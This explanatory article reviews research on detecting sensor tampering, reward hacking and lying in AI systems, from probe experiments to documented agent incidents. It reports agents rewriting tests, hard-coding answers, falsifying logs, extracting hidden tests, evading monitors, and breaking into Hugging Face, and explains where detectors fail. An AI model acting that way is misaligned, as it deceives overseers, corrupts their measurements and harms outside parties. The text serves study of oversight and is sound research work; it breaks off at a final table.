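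The researchers tried to provide better information about partial tampering by adding stories in which the auditor notices interference even though every measurement is negative, and by leaving out the one kind of disagreement that can be harmless. The results did not change significantly.

On text properties, the mixed-readings probe was notably better than the simple baselines but well below the ceiling. On function correctness, the simple baselines beat exclusion fine-tuning and all the probes that did not use true labels. Even the probe trained on true labels did badly there, though much better than the baselines.

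### Do the results support the argument?

The next table shows the results alongside the predictors' accuracy and Redwood's judgment of which datasets have the structure that should make tampering detectable. The accuracy figures are AUROCs for predicting measurements, not for detecting fakes.

| | Diamond in a vault | Generated stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
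| Forecasts of single measurements | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Forecast that all will look good | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Failed tampering leaves strong evidence | yes, but less realistic | yes | no | no |
| Fakes agree for a different reason | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Mixed-readings probe | 0.93 | best method, far from perfect | better than baselines, far below ceiling | worse than baselines |
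| Exclusion fine-tuning | 0.89 | poor | no reported gain | worse than baselines |

The probe did best on the two datasets where botched tampering leaves strong evidence, and worse on the two where it does not. This seems to fit the argument about failed attempts, but the predictors were also much weaker on the latter two. If a predictor cannot predict a case's readings, it may not represent the tampering at all, and then no probe could find it. Roger and colleagues say they do not know whether the failures reflect real problems with their methods or the artificial features of these datasets.

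One comparison within a single dataset suggests that a weak predictor is enough to make detectors perform worse. The researchers repeated the vault experiment with smaller models trained on less code. The programs were the same, so the evidence left by failed tampering was too, but every method did worse, including the probe with true labels. The experiments did not include a dataset with an excellent predictor and no evidence from failed tampering. If detectors did well on one, failed attempts would matter less than the argument implies.

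The function correctness results have another possible explanation. All the trusted programs are very short, while the untrusted ones, including those with mixed results, are longer. A probe could separate the two groups by length alone, which would not help distinguish correct long programs from incorrect ones. The predictor may also never compute whether the whole program is correct. It could compute only whether the lines that a particular test runs contain a mistake, in which case its forecasts would not depend on a single estimate of the program's correctness.

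The success on the vault is also weak evidence that mixed readings help detection. The dirtiness probe, which doesn't use them, reached 0.91, against 0.93 for the probe that does. Most of what these detectors achieved there could therefore come from complete fakes being less familiar to the predictor than real positives. The stories give somewhat better evidence, because the probe that uses mixed readings had a clearer lead. That probe also helped on text properties, even though disagreement there is not strong evidence of tampering. A complete fake in that dataset needs three separate faking instructions, and many texts with mixed readings presumably contain one or two of them, so the probe may have learned to recognise these instructions.

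These results give little support to the idea of detecting fakes by their different cause. Roger and colleagues judge that three of the datasets have the required structure, but exclusion fine-tuning did well on only one, and its success there probably has another explanation. The researchers also ran a simplified version that left out the untrusted examples with good readings. It scored 0.90, about the same as the full method's 0.89, even though those examples were supposed to teach the model to keep signs of tampering separate from the overall forecast. The simplified version still learned from thousands of programs with mixed readings, labelled as "not all good", so it may have benefited from the same partial failures as the probe.

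Exclusion fine-tuning also works only if the predictor makes its overall forecast directly from the outcome. If the predictor instead forecasts each measurement and then checks whether all the forecasts are good, the method fails because it leaves that computation intact. These are problems with one rather crude method. The Alignment Research Center proposes a procedure that checks whether the usual explanation covers a new case, but it has not been tested this way because nobody can yet run it.

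### Same answer, different method

EleutherAI tested whether one can tell from a model's internal state that it is producing answers by an unusual method. This is a more basic question than whether one can detect sensor tampering, and the experiments involved no sensors or tampering. The researchers trained language models, which they called "quirky", to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a fallible rule of thumb when it named Bob. A typical question asks whether Alice, or Bob, thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants.

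Bob's rule is often right, so in many cases both characters give the same answer for different reasons. These cases most closely resemble a fake positive.

The detectors were trained only on Alice's answers to easy questions and then tested on telling Alice from Bob on hard ones. In December 2023 the team reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the subjects where the models had learned the two behaviours most distinctly. But a detector could have got every case right just by using which of the two names was in the prompt. EleutherAI therefore repeated the experiment with sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. On most subjects, detection became harder or stayed the same.

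The best detector that used only trusted examples was one of the simplest. It computes the *Mahalanobis distance* of a new case from the trusted ones,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the model's internal state, μ is its average over the trusted examples and Σ is the matrix that describes how it varies among them. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation. If the trusted states typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a deviation of 1 is unremarkable in the first direction but ten times the usual variation in the second.

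This detector reached an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without learning from the test cases. This is called the *online* setting, and it applies to an overseer who has to catch the first anomaly. The best average rose to 0.94 in the *offline* setting, where detectors could also learn from the unlabelled test cases, as an overseer could after collecting many suspect cases. Redwood's probes also learn from untrusted examples, so their scores belong with the offline ones.

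Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, extended these experiments to Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. Their paper comes from the same group and reuses some of the Mistral results, so it does not confirm them independently. The best offline detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

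| Subject | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
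| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because an overseer without true labels would not know which detector to choose. Some of the low scores have causes other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned to distinguish the characters on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science data, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", so even Alice's hard questions looked unusual.

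The results for city populations and sentiment are more troubling. Llama learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on both subjects, but the best detectors scored 0.58 on city populations and 0.74 on sentiment. These detectors may therefore miss the difference even when a model uses a different method of answering.

High scores may also be misleading. On addition with a fixed modulus, Mistral barely learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, but the best detector still scored 0.999. It may have recognised the kind of name in the prompt rather than a change in how the model worked out the answer. This could also partly explain high scores on other subjects, since the more distinctive names were designed to signal which behaviour the model should use.

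The most encouraging result comes from questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The best offline detector averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama for these questions, compared with 0.96 and 0.77 for questions on which they disagree. Detection therefore does not seem to require a wrong answer. This supports one assumption of mechanistic anomaly detection, that the same output can come with a recognisably different internal state. It is still unclear whether that state reflects a different mechanism or only a different name.

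### Would looking at causes work better?

Most of these detectors use the position of the model's internal state, not its effect on the answer. Johnston and colleagues also tried *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the answer would change if the activity of part of the model were replaced with, for example, its average. This comes closer to identifying why the model gave its answer. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, one detector based on attribution patching scored 0.96 on Mistral, while the same scoring rule applied to the internal state itself scored 0.51.

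Over all subjects, however, the two approaches were about equally good on Mistral, at 0.850 and 0.846 with that rule, and attribution was slightly worse on Llama. Combining them did not improve on the better single methods, even though they made partly different errors. Detectors that used only the internal state were far more alike. Across subjects and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with one alternative's on Mistral and 0.99 with another's on Llama. Running several of these detectors at once would give an overseer little extra protection, because they would tend to fail on the same subjects.

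A general probe for false statements did worse. The researchers trained it on common misconceptions and correct statements, then used it to look for Bob's answers, and it averaged 0.64 on Mistral. A method that rephrased each question and measured how much the answer shifted scored 0.51. In this setting, comparing a model with its own trusted behaviour worked much better than looking for general signs of falsehood or doubt.

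EleutherAI also tried the detectors on images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The Mahalanobis detector scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier and no better than chance on one trained to resist such images. One attribution-based method did marginally better than chance on the resistant classifier. The team did not test images designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

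Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple methods may be useful as weak detectors where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will need better detectors and tests. They wonder whether models with more training are harder to monitor, since the results were worse on Llama than on Mistral. Two models are too few to show a trend, and earlier research on harmful requests found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

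### No system had a reason to tamper

In all these experiments, people decided what the unusual behaviour would be. The tampering in the vault dataset came from handwritten templates, the tampering in the stories came from instructions given to GPT-4, and EleutherAI trained its models to use a particular rule. For this reason, Roger and colleagues describe their datasets as toy versions of measurement tampering. A system that tampers to get a reward might use a wider range of methods, or fewer and more reliable ones.

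The models also had no knowledge that their overseers lacked. Asking a capable language model for the truth would solve at least some of Redwood's datasets, and Redwood got the true labels for the stories by asking GPT-4. It trained smaller models to predict measurements instead because it wanted to imitate harder cases in which a model has knowledge that no person could have taught it to report.

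Roger and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to train a system in a setting where tampering increases reward. Unlike their predictors, this system would have to understand the measurements well enough to corrupt them. Researchers could also turn the system into a predictor of the measurements its own actions will produce, and build the detector on that predictor. They could then test whether training with the detector yields a system that does the task well without tampering, which a high AUROC on a fixed dataset does not show.

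Such training would also reward any fake that the detector missed, so the model could learn to evade detection. Neither Redwood nor Johnston and colleagues tested their detectors on models that had been trained against them.

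## How has tampering by real AI agents been noticed?

Since 2025, AI agents have repeatedly interfered with their own tests without being set up to do so. Many of the known cases were discovered because a score was implausibly good or, more often, because a person or another AI model read the record of the agent's actions or the reasoning it had written down before acting. The argument about sensor tampering relies instead on measurements that contradict each other.

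### Scores that are too good

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives several early examples of models that cheated and got "impossibly high scores". Some modified the tests or the scoring code, and others got hold of the answer that METR used to check their work. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions one of METR's cases, in which OpenAI's model o3 altered the function that tells the time to trick the scoring. When a score rewards speed, the clock is a sensor, so tampering with it is sensor tampering in the narrowest sense.

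An impossible score contradicts what the overseer already knows about the task, so this knowledge acts as a second measurement. However, an agent can easily get around this check by faking a plausible score. A reported thousandfold speedup would lead the overseer to inspect the program, but a reported 20% speedup probably wouldn't. The overseer also needs to know roughly what an honest agent could achieve, which is often what the test is supposed to measure.

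### One model, three time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such attempts:

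| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An overseer who had only the scores would have arrived at the figure in the last row, which is more than 20 times the figure in the first. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure would put the model roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, while the last would mean it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The overseer couldn't tell from the scores alone which figure was right, because a pass looks the same however the agent obtained it.

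METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high, because any cheat METR missed counts as a success, or too low, because every cheat it caught counts as a failure even if Sol could have done the task honestly. Discarding the cheats doesn't help much, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Comparing one benchmark with others is a reasonable check, but it fails if the model cheats on all of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor, a coding software company, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having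 retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If agents do this widely, their scores on several benchmarks may be consistent but too high.

Whether a copied solution is tampering depends on the outcome the overseer cares about. A copy may satisfy a customer who wants a repaired program, but it misleads a tester who wants to know whether the model can repair programs, because the model gets a good score without showing that ability.

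### Held-out tests as a second measurement

A *held-out test* is one that the agent never sees and that developers run on the finished program. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting function, and the visible tests consist of three lists. The agent can store the sorted version of each list and have the function return the one that matches the input. The function then passes every visible test but fails the held-out test, which uses a fourth list. A function that really sorts passes all four tests for a single reason, which is that it can sort any list.

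The held-out test is therefore the second measurement that the argument describes. It depends on the same outcome as the visible tests, and the agent can't fake its result without knowing what it contains. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out one gives mixed readings.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with two others. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. Without telling the agents, they held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. They also flagged any change to the test files and had language models judge each final program. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

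Blatant cheating was rare on the 145 problems with clear instructions and sound tests. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated once, and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated three times. For about a fifth of these problems, Claude Code also gave "heuristic" solutions, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, each agent hard-coded the expected answers in two to four cases.

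Held-out tests were a rather poor detector. The published percentages imply that nine solutions to the clear problems passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts that, for example, missed an unusual input or ran too slowly. Three were heuristic solutions, and only two were blatant cheats. As in Redwood's dataset of programs and their tests, test results often disagree because a program is slightly wrong.

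The method also missed three heuristic solutions, which passed all the visible and held-out tests because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Two of Claude Code's three blatant cheats failed even the visible tests because it had hard-coded only some of the answers. An overseer who checked only successful programs for cheating would have missed them. In its one blatant cheat, Gemini CLI edited the test script, but its program was correct.

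The judges did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the clear problems and caught all 12 cases that Gabor and colleagues knew of. The result is less impressive because there were so few known cases and because of how they were found. Apart from spot checks, people looked mainly at solutions that one of the automatic methods had flagged, so a cheat that fooled every method would probably not have been counted.

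### When a gap is not proof of cheating

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test uses both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and each reference program passes every test.

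Zhao and colleagues measure the gap

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

An agent that passes all the visible tests and 55% of the held-out ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. A gap of 100 means that the program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

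A positive gap is reliable evidence that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether the agent gamed the tests. Zhao and colleagues treat a positive gap as a measure of reward hacking, which is clearly right for some programs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. But they also found that weaker models had larger gaps, and a weak programmer could easily produce a gap without cheating, by building every feature separately and failing to connect them.

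This may partly explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhao and colleagues found that they cheat less, while Zhong and colleagues found that they generally cheat more. Zhao's group counts incompetence along with cheating, whereas on the tasks Zhong's group used, a model can't succeed through honest incompetence.

Held-out tests are also useful only while they stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions to METR were designed to reveal such tests. Once an agent has read the held-out tests, it can write a program that passes both them and the visible tests, so the two sets of results won't contradict each other.

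### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

A more decisive method is to remove the diamond and check whether the cameras still show it. Zhong and colleagues did something similar with two coding benchmarks, using a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In the *one-off* version, a single test expects the wrong result, such as 5 when doubling 2. In the *conflicting* version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. They instructed agents to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any test that was wrong.

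An honest agent should therefore score zero. The researchers can use the pass rate as the cheating rate, without interpreting a disagreement between measurements or judging what the agent meant to do.

The models tested were from 2025. On 349 tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions. On the conflicting versions, GPT-5 cheated in 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. The rates depended heavily on the circumstances. On 103 shorter, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9% of the one-off versions. With looser instructions, its rate on the conflicting versions of these problems rose from 1% to 92%. When it could hand the task back to a person, its rate on the conflicting software tasks fell from 54% to 9%.

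Some agents rewrote the tests, while others changed the output that the tests checked. GPT-5 once returned an object that compared as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory expectations. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a program that counted how often the test had called it and gave a different answer the second time. Both programs produced consistent readings, so anyone who didn't read the code could detect the tampering only because the task was impossible.

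Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, which fits the idea that agents can't fake a measurement they don't know about. It also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance, but agents still wrote special cases for the tests they could read.

Because Zhong and colleagues knew which runs were cheats, they could measure what share of them a monitor would catch. They gave complete records of the runs to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. On the short problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheats. On the software tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one run that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop using outdated option names, but the altered test required one of them. The agent kept the old name and justified this as "backward compatibility", which it may have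 believed, and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

At these rates, for every 100 cheats detected on the software tasks, roughly 54 to 138 would go undetected. Real tasks and better monitors would give different numbers, but estimates of how many cheats go undetected are rare.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

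The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must exploit it and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that serves as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to check a second measurement, the record of their actions, to see how they had obtained the flag. They called such a scorer "causal". OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the flag alone would have earned a pass.

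The agents thus treated the flag as easy to fake and the explanation for it as hard. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to make the two agree, and the investigators saw no general method succeed by July 13. This illustrates how a second measurement makes faking harder, particularly when it concerns the cause of the first. The protection also had a harmful side effect, since the search for a consistent fake led the agents to attack other people's computers.

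Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on July 21, that the agents were looking for test solutions, and its August report still says they aimed to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 records of agent runs with substantial help from AI models that they call often unreliable, so their account of the motive is well supported but not certain.

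The break-in was closer to reconnaissance. It was not sensor tampering, because it did not change any measurement of the agents' work, but the agents' experiments with their own records do count. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified output, all of it on a small scale. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record shows "SPOOFTEST". A reader can spot this contradiction because the agent was only testing the method and had chosen an obvious marker. In a serious attempt, the false output would have matched the command.

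OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate such records, but that none affected what its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found, unless the two refer to different runs or logs.

Hugging Face and OpenAI found separate evidence of the attack, which no one had noticed at the time from the scores or the records of the runs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on July 16. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion.

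OpenAI had missed earlier signs. A security alert on June 27 led staff to a test whose agents were using the message board, but the staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, responders found that somebody had taken control of the service. They repaired the damage, but the responsible managers did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Such signs are of little use if the people who see them treat them as ordinary technical problems.

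### Which traces gave the cases away?

| Case | Main evidence of cheating | Did measurements of the result disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tasks | exploits in submissions, extraction of the answer | no |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | a model's review of the runs | no |
| *EvilGenie* | a model's review of the programs, human review | sometimes |
| *SpecBench* | held-out tests, inspection of code | yes |
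| *ImpossibleBench* | a pass on an impossible task | no, they agreed when they should not have |
| Hugging Face | security alerts, matching credentials, later the agents' records and reasoning | no |

In this small set of cases, contradictory measurements mattered most where researchers had deliberately set up a second measurement. In the other cases, the evidence came mainly from records of what the agents did. Such a record is also a measurement, but it shows how the agent produced a result, so using it is closer to checking whether the result had a different cause than usual than to looking for a measurement the agent failed to fake. People reading the record, by hand or with a language model, do the check that mechanistic anomaly detection would do inside a predictor.

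Records can also reveal attempts that don't change the score. Rogero describes Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. An agent that fails to find the key may then give an ordinary right or wrong answer, much as the vault's robot leaves no trace when it guesses the recorder's password wrong.

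Agents' written reasoning has also helped overseers notice tampering, though they can rely on it only if it reflects what the agent is doing. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. An overseer who searched only for such rationales would have missed the other 28%.

### Cases that nobody has noticed

Every case described here left a trace that somebody found, but this is very weak evidence of how often tampering leaves one. Suppose agents tamper 100 times and 60 of the attempts leave evidence that overseers notice. If the agents make another 1,000 attempts that leave no evidence, the overseers still know of only those 60.

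How cases become public adds to the problem. METR (2026) collected its incidents from published reports on models, companies' private reports and its own tests, so someone had to notice each incident and decide to report it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 incidents. In one, an agent made a fake screenshot. In another, an agent designed an exploit to erase itself after running so that checks on the files would not reveal it. Overseers caught that attempt to remove the evidence, but they would not have heard of a successful one.

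Some cheating went unnoticed at first. In one of OpenAI's training runs, an agent had to recreate a program that it could query but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI discovered this kind of gaming only after the Hugging Face attack, when it reviewed the reasoning from past runs. The review also showed that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack, they used a classifier to find falsified records. It missed some that they found in other ways, and they can't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones.

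METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring picks up overt cheating and concealment, it would probably also pick up more worrying tendencies. That inference is fairly weak, because catching careless tampering is little evidence that monitoring would catch careful tampering. METR also says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these behaviours, since they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks an ordinary pre-release test could not settle the question, because that would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

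## Is deception in general harder to detect?

Some deception is probably harder to detect than sensor tampering, but the evidence is indirect. Tampering detectors can use several measurements of the same fact, a trusted set of examples in which the overseer knows why the readings were good, and visible failed attempts at tampering. These aids are often missing when the lie is about a plan or a motive. However, researchers have recently detected some lies of this kind about as reliably as the best tampering detectors catch faked readings.

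### A lie about the alarm

When the vault's AI system falsely denies that it intends to disable the alarm next week, the overseer can ask again in different words, read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or examine its internal state. These extra measurements all come from the model that is lying, so they can all fail for the same reason. The alarm is independent of the model, but it will show nothing until next week. By contrast, the two cameras and the plate all respond today to whether the diamond is there.

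A plan may leave traces before the model carries it out, such as a request for access to the fuse box. An overseer can compare these traces with the model's answer, which gives the case much the same structure as sensor tampering.

Trusted examples are harder to collect. For the vault, somebody can open the door and look at the diamond. For a statement of intent, the overseer would have to know what the model was planning. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an apparent lie may be something else:

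- A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may simply react to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.
- When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a possible security breach to hide, it assured the President that all documents were safe. It also described its own ramrod posture, as if writing fiction.
- When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case the answer was sincere.

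Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that researchers can prove a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way of detecting the lie. Test cases can therefore include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Researchers who study tampering can usually avoid this circularity by checking the outcome.

Failed lies can sometimes be detected. In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asked the model Gemma 3 a question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. That explanation reveals the lie as clearly as a contradiction between two cameras reveals tampering. But a plain "no" to the question about the alarm has no parts that could fail separately, and an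 honest model would use the same word.

### Can a motive stay the same while the behaviour changes?

One objection to mechanistic anomaly detection is that a model with a hidden aim may act for the same reason throughout. Suppose the vault's system aims to control the building. During the trusted period it guards the diamond well, because it would be replaced if it guarded badly. Later it lets an accomplice in, because doing so now serves the same aim. That aim explains both actions, so a detector that looked for a change of motive would find none.

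The objection is weaker against a test of sensor readings. On a trusted set without tampering, the cameras show a diamond because a diamond is there, whatever the system's motive for protecting it. The overseer can therefore be wrong about the motive and still be right about why the cameras show a diamond. When the system later fakes the readings, they have a different cause.

Christiano is more hopeful about hidden aims. The Alignment Research Center's late 2022 post describes a model that predicts videos but whose aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts accurately in training to survive, then deliberately gives wrong answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours serve the same aim and use the same parts of the model, but the answers vary for different reasons. In training, the model consistently chooses to be honest, so its answers change only when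 its beliefs about the videos change. During the rebellion, they change depending on which falsehood is useful. A detector that explained the *variation* in the answers might therefore flag the first strategic lie.

For example, suppose a trusted set contains 1,000 questions about whether certain actions would set off the alarm. The model answers "yes" to 500 and "no" to 500, always saying what it believes. On a new question, it believes the answer is "yes" but says "no". An explanation in which answers follow beliefs covers all 1,000 trusted answers but not the new one.

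Comparing the cause of a new answer with the causes of answers in a trusted set can expose a lie only if the model was honest about that subject in the trusted set. People can check answers about the alarm, but not answers about the model's aims. If a trusted set contains 1,000 questions like "Do you have goals we did not give you?", a model with a hidden aim may have answered "no" every time to hide it. Its next denial would then have the same cause as the earlier ones, so the comparison would not flag it.

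Even if a detector flags the turn, developers may be unable to act on the warning. Normally they could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. But the Alignment Research Center notes that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to work out the right answer.

It is also harder to know what to look for inside the model when detecting deception in general. A predictor that tracks objects should represent the diamond somewhere, so there should be a representation to search for. It is less clear what "intends to deceive" corresponds to in a computation. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* asks how a description in terms of intentions, such as "it is deceiving us", relates to a description of the algorithm a model runs.

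### How well do lie detectors work?

Most recent work is on detecting lies, meaning statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. This is a narrower target than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published linear probes on models playing characters who contradict facts, and notes that some probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained to detect lies.

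In one of the best-known results, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in February 2025 that a linear probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. They trained it on pairs of examples in which the same factual sentence follows an instruction to be honest in one and to deceive in the other. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2%. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, which covers both lies that a prompt asks for and lies that a model learns through training. Cooney and colleagues report that this kind of probe and a method based on follow-up questions performed near chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings.

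Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, suspected that some of the trained "liars" in earlier tests did not believe the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One believed that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers compared these models with ones that had only received a prompt telling them to lie about trivia:

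| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC here compares lies with honest answers. The first probe still ranked the trained lies fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary answers was almost useless.

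A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues attribute this partly to having kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weak detector may still be useful alongside other tools.

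Detectors may also learn the features of particular kinds of lie rather than of lying in general. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They asked a model the same question neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictory answers. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies could hardly recognise *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Training on one kind of false claim of inability did help detectors recognise another, which suggests that they relied on surface similarity.

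Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 labelled conversations, most of which they built by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. Some of their probes read many layers and many words at once, whereas earlier probes usually read a single layer. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents have instructions to pursue a secret side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agents' actions.

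More relevant to the lie about the alarm is a test with eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal in conversations with the same structure. The denial was a lie for one and the truth for the other. No reader could tell them apart from the visible text, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Over all eight models, the results were less even:

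| Hidden goal | AUROC for false denials |
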